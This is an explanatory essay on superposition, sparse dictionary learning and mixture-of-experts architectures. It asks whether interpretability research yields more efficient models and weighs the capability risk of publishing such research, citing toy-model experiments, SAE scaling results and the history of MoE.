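# Does research on superposition and sparse dictionary learning point toward more efficient AI architectures?

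## Superposition, sparse dictionary learning and efficient architectures explained

Superposition occurs when a neural network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Sparse dictionary learning is a group of methods for separating those concepts so that people can inspect them one at a time. Both topics belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by examining its internal numbers. Researchers do much of this work for safety reasons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) hoped that a complete list of the concepts inside a model would help people rule out behavior such as deliberate deception.

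Research on superposition might also help developers build models that do the same work with less computing, if it shows exactly how a network packs many features into relatively few neurons. Developers would then reach a given level of ability sooner, leaving less time for the safety problems that the research set out to solve. The capability risk of this research is the chance that publishing it makes AI systems stronger sooner, beyond what it adds to safety. A finding that engineers already have, or would soon have reached by trial and error, adds little to that risk even if it is useful to them.

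### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. For each token, it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. Each layer takes a linear function of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream, so the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

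Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, work on each token separately. A feed-forward layer multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get one number per neuron, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a vector of the same width as the stream. The simplest nonlinear function in common use is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

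If the stream has d dimensions and the layer has H neurons, the two matrices together hold 2dH weights. Each weight requires about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token, one multiplication and one addition. H is typically four times d, so the neurons soon outnumber the dimensions through which they communicate. Elhage and colleagues note that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

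### Features and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, for example that the text is in French or that it mentions a dog. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, the numbers that a layer produces. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation vector extends along that direction, and when several properties are present, their contributions add up. Word vectors gave early evidence for this, because subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

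The picture of features as single directions is an approximation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites models that arrange days and months around a circle, which takes up a plane rather than a single direction. There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors mostly meant properties that would each get their own neuron in a sufficiently large network.

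In real networks, neurons often don't line up with features in this way. A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

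Superposition is one explanation. A space of m dimensions has only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with m. A network can therefore give a separate direction to far more than m features, and any one neuron will contribute to many of them. The drawback is interference, an error in which one active feature looks like a slight activation of others that overlap with it.

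A network can have polysemantic neurons without being in superposition. Shi and colleagues imagine two features that lie along the axes of two neurons, then rotate both features by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the features' directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. The number of monosemantic neurons is therefore a poor measure of how much superposition a network contains.

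### The toy model

To study superposition where they knew the features in advance, Elhage and colleagues invented the features themselves. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. When S is high the data have feature sparsity, meaning that any one feature is absent from most inputs. A small network compresses the n numbers into a vector h with only m dimensions, m being smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild them:

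h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in h. Multiplying h by the transposed matrix Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each direction, which measures how far h points that way, and b adds a constant (a bias) to each result. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², weighted by each feature's importance. For comparison, the researchers also trained a linear version, which is identical except that it lacks the ReLU.

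The network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning present in most inputs, it learned perpendicular directions for the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it kept all five. If they were also equally important and each was active on 5 percent of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon. The linear version did not show superposition at any level of sparsity. It kept only the most important features, one per dimension, and dropped the rest.

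The arithmetic of the pentagon explains the difference. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while directions two steps apart have a dot product of −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the two negative readings without changing the true reading. A bias of −0.31 would remove the two false positives but also lower the true reading to 0.69, and training makes up for some of this by lengthening the direction vectors. The linear network cannot remove any of the four false readings, so they all count as error.

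The filter fails when features are active together. If the first and third features in the pentagon are both active, their sum points in exactly the same direction as the second. Before the bias is added, the value for the second feature is 0.62 although it is absent, while the values for the two present features are only 0.19 each. This error is large, but if each feature is active 5 percent of the time, two or more are active together on only about 2 percent of inputs. If each were active half the time, that would happen on 81 percent of inputs. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse enough that they are rarely active together.

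The tradeoff can be calculated exactly in an even smaller case. Shi and colleagues take two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and store them in a single dimension as +1 and −1. If the dimension stores only one feature, the expected squared error is p. If it stores both, errors occur only when both are active and cancel out, so the expected squared error is 2p². At p = 0.05, the two errors are 0.05 and 0.005. This tenfold reduction depends on a nonlinear readout, because a linear one can explain at most half the variance of either feature, however sparse they become.

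*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves a general version of this result for a close variant of the toy model. It measures how much the best network improves on one that outputs only zeros. Without overlapping directions, or without a nonlinearity, the improvement is of order pm. With a cubic function in place of the ReLU, it rises to order pm³ if there are more than m³ features and each is active on fewer than about one input in m³.

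Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from their toy results that each real network is a noisy simulation of a larger, much sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron. They also suggested that mixture-of-experts models, described below, exploit the same sparsity in a different way and should need less superposition. They called it "very unclear" how far the toy results carry over to full-size models. The toy features are invented and independent of one another, and the network only has to store and reconstruct them. In a further experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features, and it also handled more features than it had neurons once the features were sparse enough.

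### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy model the experimenter can look up W. In a trained language model the feature directions are unknown, and all that researchers have is a large stock of activation vectors. Sparse dictionary learning looks for a large set of directions dᵢ such that each activation vector x is approximately a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on that input, and it is zero for most i. The problem has more unknowns than equations, and only the sparsity requirement makes it solvable. Even when the directions are known, finding the sparsest solution exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues therefore used an approximation, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs little enough compute that they could train it on 8 billion activation vectors. They also chose it because a more powerful method might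 recover features that the model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own feed-forward layers.

An SAE is a wide one-layer network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

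The first line is the encoder. It turns the activation vector x into a longer vector z, whose entries are the latents. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the columns of W_dec in proportion to the latents, and those columns are the dictionary of directions. Researchers hope that each latent matches one feature, but nothing in the construction guarantees it. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

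The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the latents' values, and it pushes most latents to zero. Without a limit like this, an SAE with more latents than x has dimensions could copy its input perfectly without separating its features.

The L1 penalty is meant to limit the number of active latents, but it also shrinks their values because it increases with their size. Suppose a single latent should have the value a, and its direction has length 1. Training minimizes (a − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's actual value and λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, so the latent is always too low.

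Gao and colleagues avoided this with a different encoder:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. This makes the L1 penalty unnecessary, so the loss is just ‖x − x̂‖². Researchers can also set the number of active latents directly instead of tuning λ. With the same number of active latents, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU SAEs, and the difference grew as the SAEs got larger.

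SAEs can be very wide. Bricken's group trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao's group trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Because x̂ never equals x exactly, researchers also run the language model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much worse its predictions become, a difference called the reconstruction loss gap.

An SAE currently saves little computation, even though perhaps only a hundred of its millions of units are active at once. The encoder has to calculate a value for every latent before TopK can discard nearly all of them, so most of the arithmetic goes into units that end up at zero. To save that work, a network needs a way to identify beforehand, with little computation, which units to skip.

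### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer, or MoE layer, has such a way. It replaces one feed-forward layer with many small feed-forward networks, the experts, and adds a router, usually a single small matrix, which gives every expert a score for the current token. Only the k experts with the highest scores run. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, write the output as

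y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is a weight that the router derives from its score. The other experts do no work on that token, but the machine must still store them. This is why MoE models have two parameter counts: active parameters, the weights that the model uses for one token, and total parameters, all the weights that it stores.

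In a model with a 1,000-dimensional stream, an ordinary ("dense") feed-forward layer might have 4,000 neurons. An MoE layer might instead have 64 experts of 1,000 neurons each and run four of them per token.

| | Dense layer | MoE layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons stored | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Neurons run per token | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Total parameters | 8 million | 128 million |
| Active parameters | 8 million | 8 million |

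The router adds only 64,000 weights. The MoE layer has 16 times as many neurons but does almost the same arithmetic per token. Its routing sparsity, the share of experts active per token, is 4 in 64, or about 6 percent. Jha's group uses "sparsity" for the inverse ratio, so a larger number means sparser routing. An MoE is called fine-grained if it has many small experts instead of a few large ones.

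Over a whole model the ratio is less extreme, because the attention layers and some other parts run for every token. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on a byte-level model, calculates active parameters as the total minus the expert parameters, plus the expert parameters multiplied by k/E, where E is the number of experts. If the layer above belonged to a model with another 22 million always-active parameters, the model would have 150 million parameters in total and 30 million active, a ratio of five.

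Current mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are much sparser than earlier ones. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with 314 billion parameters that activates about 13.2 billion of them, running 8 of 384 routed experts in each MoE layer. Kimi K2 also runs 8 of 384 and activates 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

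Routing sparsity is easy to confuse with three other kinds of sparsity. Feature sparsity is a property of the data and what the network represents in it. Activation sparsity means that most neurons are inactive on a given input, which may or may not save computation, as the TopK encoder illustrates. Weight sparsity means that most connections are zero for all inputs. A network can have any one of these without the others.

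### Four senses of "more efficient"

Researchers judge a language model's predictions by its loss, a measure of how little probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A more efficient architecture reaches a lower loss with the same amount of a given resource, which can be any of four kinds.

One measure of efficiency is training computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Jha and colleagues compared MoE and dense models with equal active parameters and equal amounts of training text. When all the text was fresh, the MoE models reached a lower loss, so they were more efficient by this measure. When a smaller set of text was repeated 32 times, the dense models did better. A gain per training FLOP can therefore depend on how much data is available.

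Inference computation is the computation needed to run the finished model, about two FLOPs per active parameter per token. Reducing it can require more training computation. A developer who expects heavy use may train a small model on far more text, even though a larger model could reach the same loss with less training computation, because the small model uses less computation for each answer.

Stored parameters determine how much memory a model occupies, and MoE models tend to need a lot. *REACT* (2026) describes an image-generating transformer whose feed-forward layers were replaced with experts. One version uses 0.375 times as many feed-forward parameters per token as the dense original but stores 4.125 times as many. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether memory or arithmetic is scarcer.

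Developers ultimately pay for time on real hardware, which the other three measures predict imperfectly. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips have to fetch the experts' weights from memory and send tokens to whichever machine holds the right expert. As the number of experts grows, each receives fewer tokens at a time, and the chips' work breaks up into small, inefficient pieces. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* notes that past some point, savings in FLOPs no longer shorten the running time.

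Papers often use total parameters as a proxy for memory and active parameters as a proxy for inference FLOPs, as *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026) does. The active parameter count can mislead, especially in small models. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) lists an MoE model with 302 million active parameters, but about 98 million of them belong to the input embedding, a table from which the model looks up one row per token with almost no arithmetic.

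Superposition saves width, the number of dimensions needed to hold a given set of features, which is not one of the four resources. Narrow activations may lead to more efficient models, but not necessarily. For example, reading a million features out of a 4,000-dimensional stream with a linear map takes 4 billion weights. Shi and colleagues therefore insist that any claim about efficiency name the resource saved, and they found no general result in the literature showing that superposition reduces either the parameters a model needs or the arithmetic of running it.

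## The case that superposition research points toward better architectures

Superposition research could help designers find where current models waste computation, although no general result ties superposition to fewer parameters or less arithmetic. The case combines four claims. The features in a language model are much sparser than its neurons. Interference between features that share neurons makes the model less accurate. Most of the arithmetic in a feed-forward layer goes into neurons that turn out to be inactive, and a better design could avoid it. Finally, designers can learn something about these problems from superposition research that they would not otherwise have found.

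### Features are sparser than neurons

Some features must be rare because the things they stand for are rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people with little public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give a rough measurement of how rarely features are active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so even in the smallest SAE the average latent was active on less than 0.03 percent of tokens. These figures depend partly on the L1 penalty used in training. The SAEs also left up to 35 percent of the variance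 in the activations unexplained, so they may have missed some active features.

Neurons are also sparse, but less so than features. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 7 percent of the feed-forward neurons in Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model, are active on an average token. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer (16 percent) were active. By these figures, a neuron is active a few hundred times as often as a typical feature. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the figures come from different models and different parts of them. The ratio is about what we would expect if each neuron helped represent many features, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that superposition in large language models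 is still a hypothesis.

### What sharing neurons costs

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network improves when its features share fewer neurons. They trained small networks to judge whether an input satisfied a logical formula with eight clauses. Each clause contained four true-or-false variables, none shared with another clause, and the formula was true if all four variables in at least one clause were true. Each clause therefore acted as a feature that the researchers knew in advance.

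Researchers took a trained network with eight neurons, split each neuron in two, and divided its input connections between the halves. They removed the smallest weights so that the new network had 16 neurons but no more nonzero weights than the old one. After further training, the original network reached 78.7 percent accuracy. The split network reached 99.4 percent when the split kept each clause's variables together and 88.7 percent when it divided the connections at random.

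Random splitting reduces collisions because a neuron can fully mix up two clauses only if it has connections to all eight of their variables. After a random split, each half keeps any given connection about half the time, so it keeps all eight about one time in 256. Splitting also doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to about 1/128 of what it was.

The method also improved image classifiers, in some cases doubling their accuracy. In one test on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network of 32 neurons split four ways did as well as an ordinary network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. The gains shrank as the networks got wider, unless the number of classes grew too. Kong's group did not test transformers and describes the method as a proof of concept. Still, the results are good evidence that interference reduces accuracy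 when neurons are scarce.

### Counting FLOPs instead of neurons

Elhage and colleagues accept that superposition helps a network with a fixed number of neurons, possibly a lot, but they argue that the real constraint is FLOPs, not neurons. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, FLOPs rise with the number of neurons because each neuron takes the same arithmetic whether or not it is active, but other designs can add neurons without a proportional increase in FLOPs.

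Suppose ten independent features are each active on 1 percent of tokens and share one neuron. All ten are absent on 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent, of tokens, so the neuron fires on the other 9.6 percent. Two or more features are active together on about 0.4 percent of tokens. Each feature could instead have its own neuron, but in a model with a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, each neuron has 2,000 weights and takes 4,000 FLOPs per token.

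| | One shared neuron | Ten dedicated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with a collision | 0.4% | 0% |
| Weights stored | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| FLOPs per token in a dense layer | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| FLOPs per token if only active neurons cost anything | 382 | 400 |

In a dense layer, the dedicated neurons take ten times as much arithmetic as the shared neuron, to remove an error that occurs on 0.4 percent of tokens. If only active neurons required arithmetic, the dedicated neurons would take just 5 percent more. That difference comes entirely from collisions, when the shared neuron fires once and two or more dedicated neurons fire. A designer could then split every polysemantic neuron with almost no increase in FLOPs.

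The example overstates the shared neuron's advantage, because that neuron cannot show *which* of the ten features is present. To tell them apart, a network has to spread each feature over several neurons, so each feature activates several neurons instead of one. Elhage's group compared arrangements by how much they reduced the loss per neuron activation. Their preliminary results suggested that superposition was not the best arrangement, although it became as good as dedicated neurons in the limit of very rare features. One possible reason is that rarer features collide less often, which leaves less to gain by separating them. At 1 percent per feature, 4.5 percent of the shared neuron's firings are collisions, but at 0.1 percent, only 0.45 percent are.

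Dedicated neurons also take up ten times as much memory. If memory limits the number of neurons, sharing them between features can reduce the loss even when there is no interference. Bricken and colleagues imagine four features, exactly one of which is present at a time, each predicting a different next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts that token perfectly but assigns equal probability to the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for the first two features, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69. The FLOP argument therefore applies only as long as designers have enough memory to store more neurons.

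### How much of the saving is real

Elhage's group considered the assumption that inactive neurons use no compute "likely too optimistic", and offered mixture-of-experts models as a partial version of the same idea. Neurons that process German text aren't needed for French text, so a designer can put them in an expert that the router skips. However, neurons can only be skipped in blocks. If the ten dedicated neurons sit in experts that each run on a tenth of tokens, and the router always picks the right expert when a feature is present, the ten neurons take 4,000 FLOPs per token on average, the same as the one shared neuron in the dense layer. In a model that runs 8 of 384 experts, they would take about 830.

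On this account, superposition exploits the gap between how often neurons are active and how often features are, and MoE uses up that same gap, so Elhage's group expected MoE models to need less superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) report results that point the same way for toy and full-size models.

Cetin and colleagues tried skipping neurons one at a time instead of in blocks. They added a mild L1 penalty on the neurons of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reduced the average number of active neurons per layer from 911 to fewer than 30. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks hardly changed, going from 46.4 to 46.2 percent. But the model ran only 19 percent faster with code specially written to skip the inactive neurons.

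Part of the reason is that the program must do some of the arithmetic before it can skip the rest, as in an SAE's encoder. Feed-forward layers in recent models usually have three matrices instead of two, and the extra one is used to compute a gate for each neuron, which is zero when the neuron is inactive. The program must compute all the gates first, so it can save at most two thirds of the layer's arithmetic. If feed-forward layers account for 80 percent of a model's FLOPs, perfect skipping would save just over half of the total. Much of that saving disappears in practice because GPUs, the chips that run most large models, handle dense blocks of numbers far more efficiently than scattered ones. The waste described in the FLOP argument is real, but most of it is hard to recover on current hardware except in blocks.

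### What the research tells designers

Elhage and colleagues were interested in MoE models as an example of how a model might avoid superposition and still be competitive. They did not present their argument as a discovery about efficiency. They wrote that MoE models were already well studied and that superposition did not change "the capabilities case for them". If anything, they thought, superposition might explain why MoE models had helped less than one would expect from the initial argument for them. A dense model that packs many features into its neurons already has some of the benefit that experts would bring.

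Since the toy-model paper appeared in 2022, MoE has become the dominant design for large language models. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it "the main way production systems decouple model capacity from inference cost". There is now much less disappointment with MoE for superposition to explain. MoE's success supports the idea that the gap between neurons and features was worth exploiting, but engineers were building MoE language models by 2017, so they did not need the theory to find that gap.

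Kong and colleagues provide better evidence that the theory can lead to new designs. They started from the superposition hypothesis, predicted that spreading the same weights over more neurons would help most when features were crowded, and confirmed it. They conclude that insights from interpretability "can guide architecture design". However, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari had already used random sparse connections in 2020 to test whether wider networks do better with the same number of parameters. And in Kong and colleagues' tests on images, splitting the weights based on estimated features did no better than splitting them randomly, so a designer could have got the same gain without knowing anything about the features.

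In the logical task, knowing the features raised accuracy from 88.7 to 99.4 percent, a gain that random splitting could not produce. Kong's group think that their method for estimating features in images failed to find the right ones, and that SAEs might do better. If SAEs could find features accurately enough to produce a similar gain in a language model, interpretability research would directly improve efficiency, but this is still a conjecture.

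### The opposite advice

Other researchers have drawn the opposite lesson. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained versions of the toy model and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks the weights a little at each step. Strong weight decay shrank the directions of rare features to nothing, so the network ignored those features. With weak decay, or with a reversed version that pushed every direction toward length 1, the network kept nearly all the features in overlapping directions. When features were sparse, the networks with more superposition had much lower losses.

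Liu's group also found signs of strong superposition in real language models, and they suggest that designers encourage it. Smaller models could then match larger ones that have less superposition, and training could become more efficient. Their example is nGPT, a transformer that keeps its hidden vectors and the rows of its weight matrices at length 1, so none of them can shrink toward zero. nGPT performs better than a standard transformer, but fixing the lengths also changes training, so the improvement could have causes other than superposition.

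The two kinds of advice have different consequences for safety. A network with less superposition should be easier to interpret, so the advice that follows from the FLOP argument should improve both efficiency and interpretability. Liu's group warns that encouraging superposition may make models harder to interpret and cause difficulties for AI safety.

### Whether the research points anywhere

If the same theory supports both designs with more superposition and designs with less, a designer can't use it to choose between them. The designer would still have to build both kinds of model and compare them, as engineers do without a theory.

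Within a given architecture, either change will probably bring little benefit. Elhage and colleagues note that training should settle at an amount of superposition where slightly more or less makes no difference to the loss, since otherwise the network would have learned a different amount. They drew the hopeful conclusion that one could reduce superposition slightly with almost no increase in loss. By the same reasoning, a slight change in either direction brings almost no improvement. Larger gains require changing the best amount of superposition, for example by making inactive neurons use little compute, or removing a pressure like weight decay that keeps the network from reaching that amount.

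Even then the gain may have a particular form. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the loss of a large, well-trained language model is approximately

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where τ measures the length of training, m is the width of the stream, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. The term c_m/m is the error from interference between features in superposition. In their hypothesis the exponents are fixed, and changes of architecture, MoE included, alter only the coefficients c. Neither kind of advice would then make models improve faster as they grow.

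A lower coefficient could still make training more efficient. Under Liu and Gore's formulas for dense models of the best shape, the computation needed to reach a given loss is proportional to the square of c_m, so lowering c_m by 10 percent would reduce training computation by 19 percent. They leave it to future work to measure how changes in architecture affect the coefficients.

The two kinds of advice also conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different parts of the model. Liu's group focuses mainly on the width of the residual stream. Every layer reads the whole stream for every token, so leaving a dimension idle saves no computation, and it makes sense to pack in as many features as possible. The FLOP argument concerns the neurons inside feed-forward layers, where a design can skip idle units. Liu and Gore likewise expect MoE to affect mainly the depth coefficient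 c_ℓ, which reflects how well the layers transform information, and to affect c_m less.

A designer could therefore follow both, letting features share dimensions in the stream and giving them more dedicated neurons in the layers. This is coherent, but it leads to a very large number of mostly inactive neurons attached to a comparatively narrow stream, and MoE models already have that structure.

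## The case that this research carries little capability risk

If developers already use the best design that anyone can derive from superposition research, publishing the research will hardly speed them up. This is one of four largely independent reasons to think the capability risk is low, so someone who rejects one of them can still accept the conclusion.

### Sparse autoencoders come after training

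A sparse autoencoder (SAE) plays no part in producing the model it explains. Researchers usually train it on activations saved from a model whose weights are frozen. Elhage and colleagues considered it an advantage that this approach doesn't risk damaging the model's performance. Because the weights don't change, fitting an SAE doesn't improve the model's performance either. An SAE can also be much larger than the layer it is trained on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of one 32 times as wide.

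Running an SAE alongside the model only adds computation. The SAE takes an activation vector as input, so the model must first do all the computation that produces that vector. If the residual stream has d dimensions and the SAE has 32d latents, the encoder has 32d² weights. An ordinary feed-forward layer with 4d neurons has 8d², so the encoder alone takes four times as much arithmetic as the layer. The model's predictions also get worse if it continues from the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original vector.

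This objection applies only partly to transcoders, which are sparse networks that learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input and so could take the layer's place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes Circuit Tracer, a method that replaces a model's feed-forward layers with "cross-layer" transcoders to trace how features influence one another. The replacement is still an approximation, though, and each latent has a separate output vector for its own layer and every later one. In a 50-layer model, a latent in the first layer would have 50 output vectors, which makes this a poor way to save memory.

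Engineers could also benefit from an SAE without running it in a product. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) point out that a reliable way to detect whether a network has learned a concept could help developers fine-tune it much faster. The compute needed to run SAEs therefore keeps the risk low only if such indirect uses bring little benefit.

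### Interpretability usually costs performance

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several researchers for their opinions, and Stephen Casper replied that interpretability tools "often trade off with capabilities". Casper's examples included disentanglement (training a network to keep different concepts in different units), modularity, bottlenecks and compression, all of which tend to make networks more interpretable but worse at their tasks. Casper allowed for exceptions, such as tools for editing models and some architectures. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more efficient or capable.

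The toy model shows the same tradeoff. When Elhage's group added an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, superposition disappeared, but the loss rose because the network stopped representing its less important features.

SoLU looks like an exception. This activation function makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that a few dominate and become more monosemantic. Hobbhahn and Chan cite it as a gain in interpretability with almost no loss of performance. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the weaker neurons stay polysemantic, and a later normalization step can amplify their activations again. The network keeps some of its superposition, which may be why its performance barely suffers.

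Evidence from larger models is mixed. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks, and weight-sparse transformers take substantially more computation to train. But *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, 2026) attributes the tradeoff to how people have designed such models, and reports interpretable language models that perform as well as equivalent opaque ones.

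In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained models with and without a module that expresses most of each prediction in terms of concepts, many of them from a labeled library of over 33,000. Over a thousandfold range of training computation, the module added a small penalty that did not grow with scale. The module makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only 4 percent in their largest model, Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B's benchmark scores came within about 10 percent of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. It is unusually large for an interpretable model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most interpretable architectures have been tested only at small or moderate scale.

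These results are evidence against the claim that making a model interpretable must make it worse. But the case for low risk depends only on the weaker claim that interpretability does not make models better, because an interpretable model that only matches an ordinary one gives developers no new capability.

However, a model can be worse at a task and still be more efficient. Compression is on Casper's list because a compressed model usually does its task less well, but it may need so much less memory that developers prefer it anyway. Casper's observation supports the low-risk view only if interpretable designs perform worse than other designs that use the same compute and memory.

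### Engineers built sparse models first

Mixtures of experts date back to 1991, and Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (*Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, 2017) made them a practical way to enlarge language models. They reasoned that the number of parameters limits how much information a network can absorb, but in an ordinary network every parameter adds to the computation needed for every example. They switched whole blocks of the network on and off because GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching.

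"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" compared models that all used about 8 million multiplications and additions per word. A model with four experts, all always active, did about as well as ordinary models. A model with 4,096 experts, four active at a time, had 24 percent lower perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so its loss was about 0.27 lower.

By 2021, sparse designs had also done well in a broad comparison. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) compared dozens of proposed changes to the transformer and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. The exceptions included mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, the Switch Transformer, which sends each token to a single expert, and product key memory, a large table from which each token retrieves a few entries. All three improved results by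 adding many parameters with roughly the same number of operations per token. The comparison was not independent, since its authors included Shazeer and Fedus, the lead author of the Switch Transformer paper, and it used the codebase in which the MoE and Switch designs for transformers originated. Product key memory is close to the ideal in the FLOP argument, because it has a huge number of small units and each token uses only a few. Researchers had proposed it by 2019, three years before the toy-model paper.

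Engineers have since arrived at fine-grained experts by a similar route. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) began with a problem they called "knowledge hybridity". If a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each one receives tokens on such varied subjects that it has to store unrelated kinds of knowledge. This is much like polysemanticity, but in experts instead of neurons.

DeepSeekMoE splits each expert in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model into smaller ones and runs proportionally more of them. If 16 experts become 64 and the router picks eight instead of two, the computation stays the same, but the number of possible combinations rises from 120 to about 4.4 billion. With these smaller experts and some that run for every token, a 2-billion-parameter model matched an older MoE design with 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation. DeepSeekMoE appeared after "Toy Models of Superposition",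 so it can't show that engineers had the idea first, but it does show that they could justify it by thinking about how experts specialize.

This history is strong evidence that developers did not need superposition theory to arrive at MoE, but weaker evidence about improvements that nobody has found yet. It supports a low estimate of the risk only if engineers would find those improvements about as soon without the theory as with it.

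### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers spent years building human understanding of chess and Go into their programs, which then lost to programs based on large-scale search and, in Go, learning from self-play. General methods also overtook knowledge-based ones in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton says built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning.

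In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a blog post about an architecture that interpretability work had inspired, Chan wrote that this lesson applies to "almost all attempts to build additional structure" into neural networks. The exceptions that came up in the discussion were attention, residual connections (which let each layer add its output to the stream), better ways of encoding word positions, and layer normalization.

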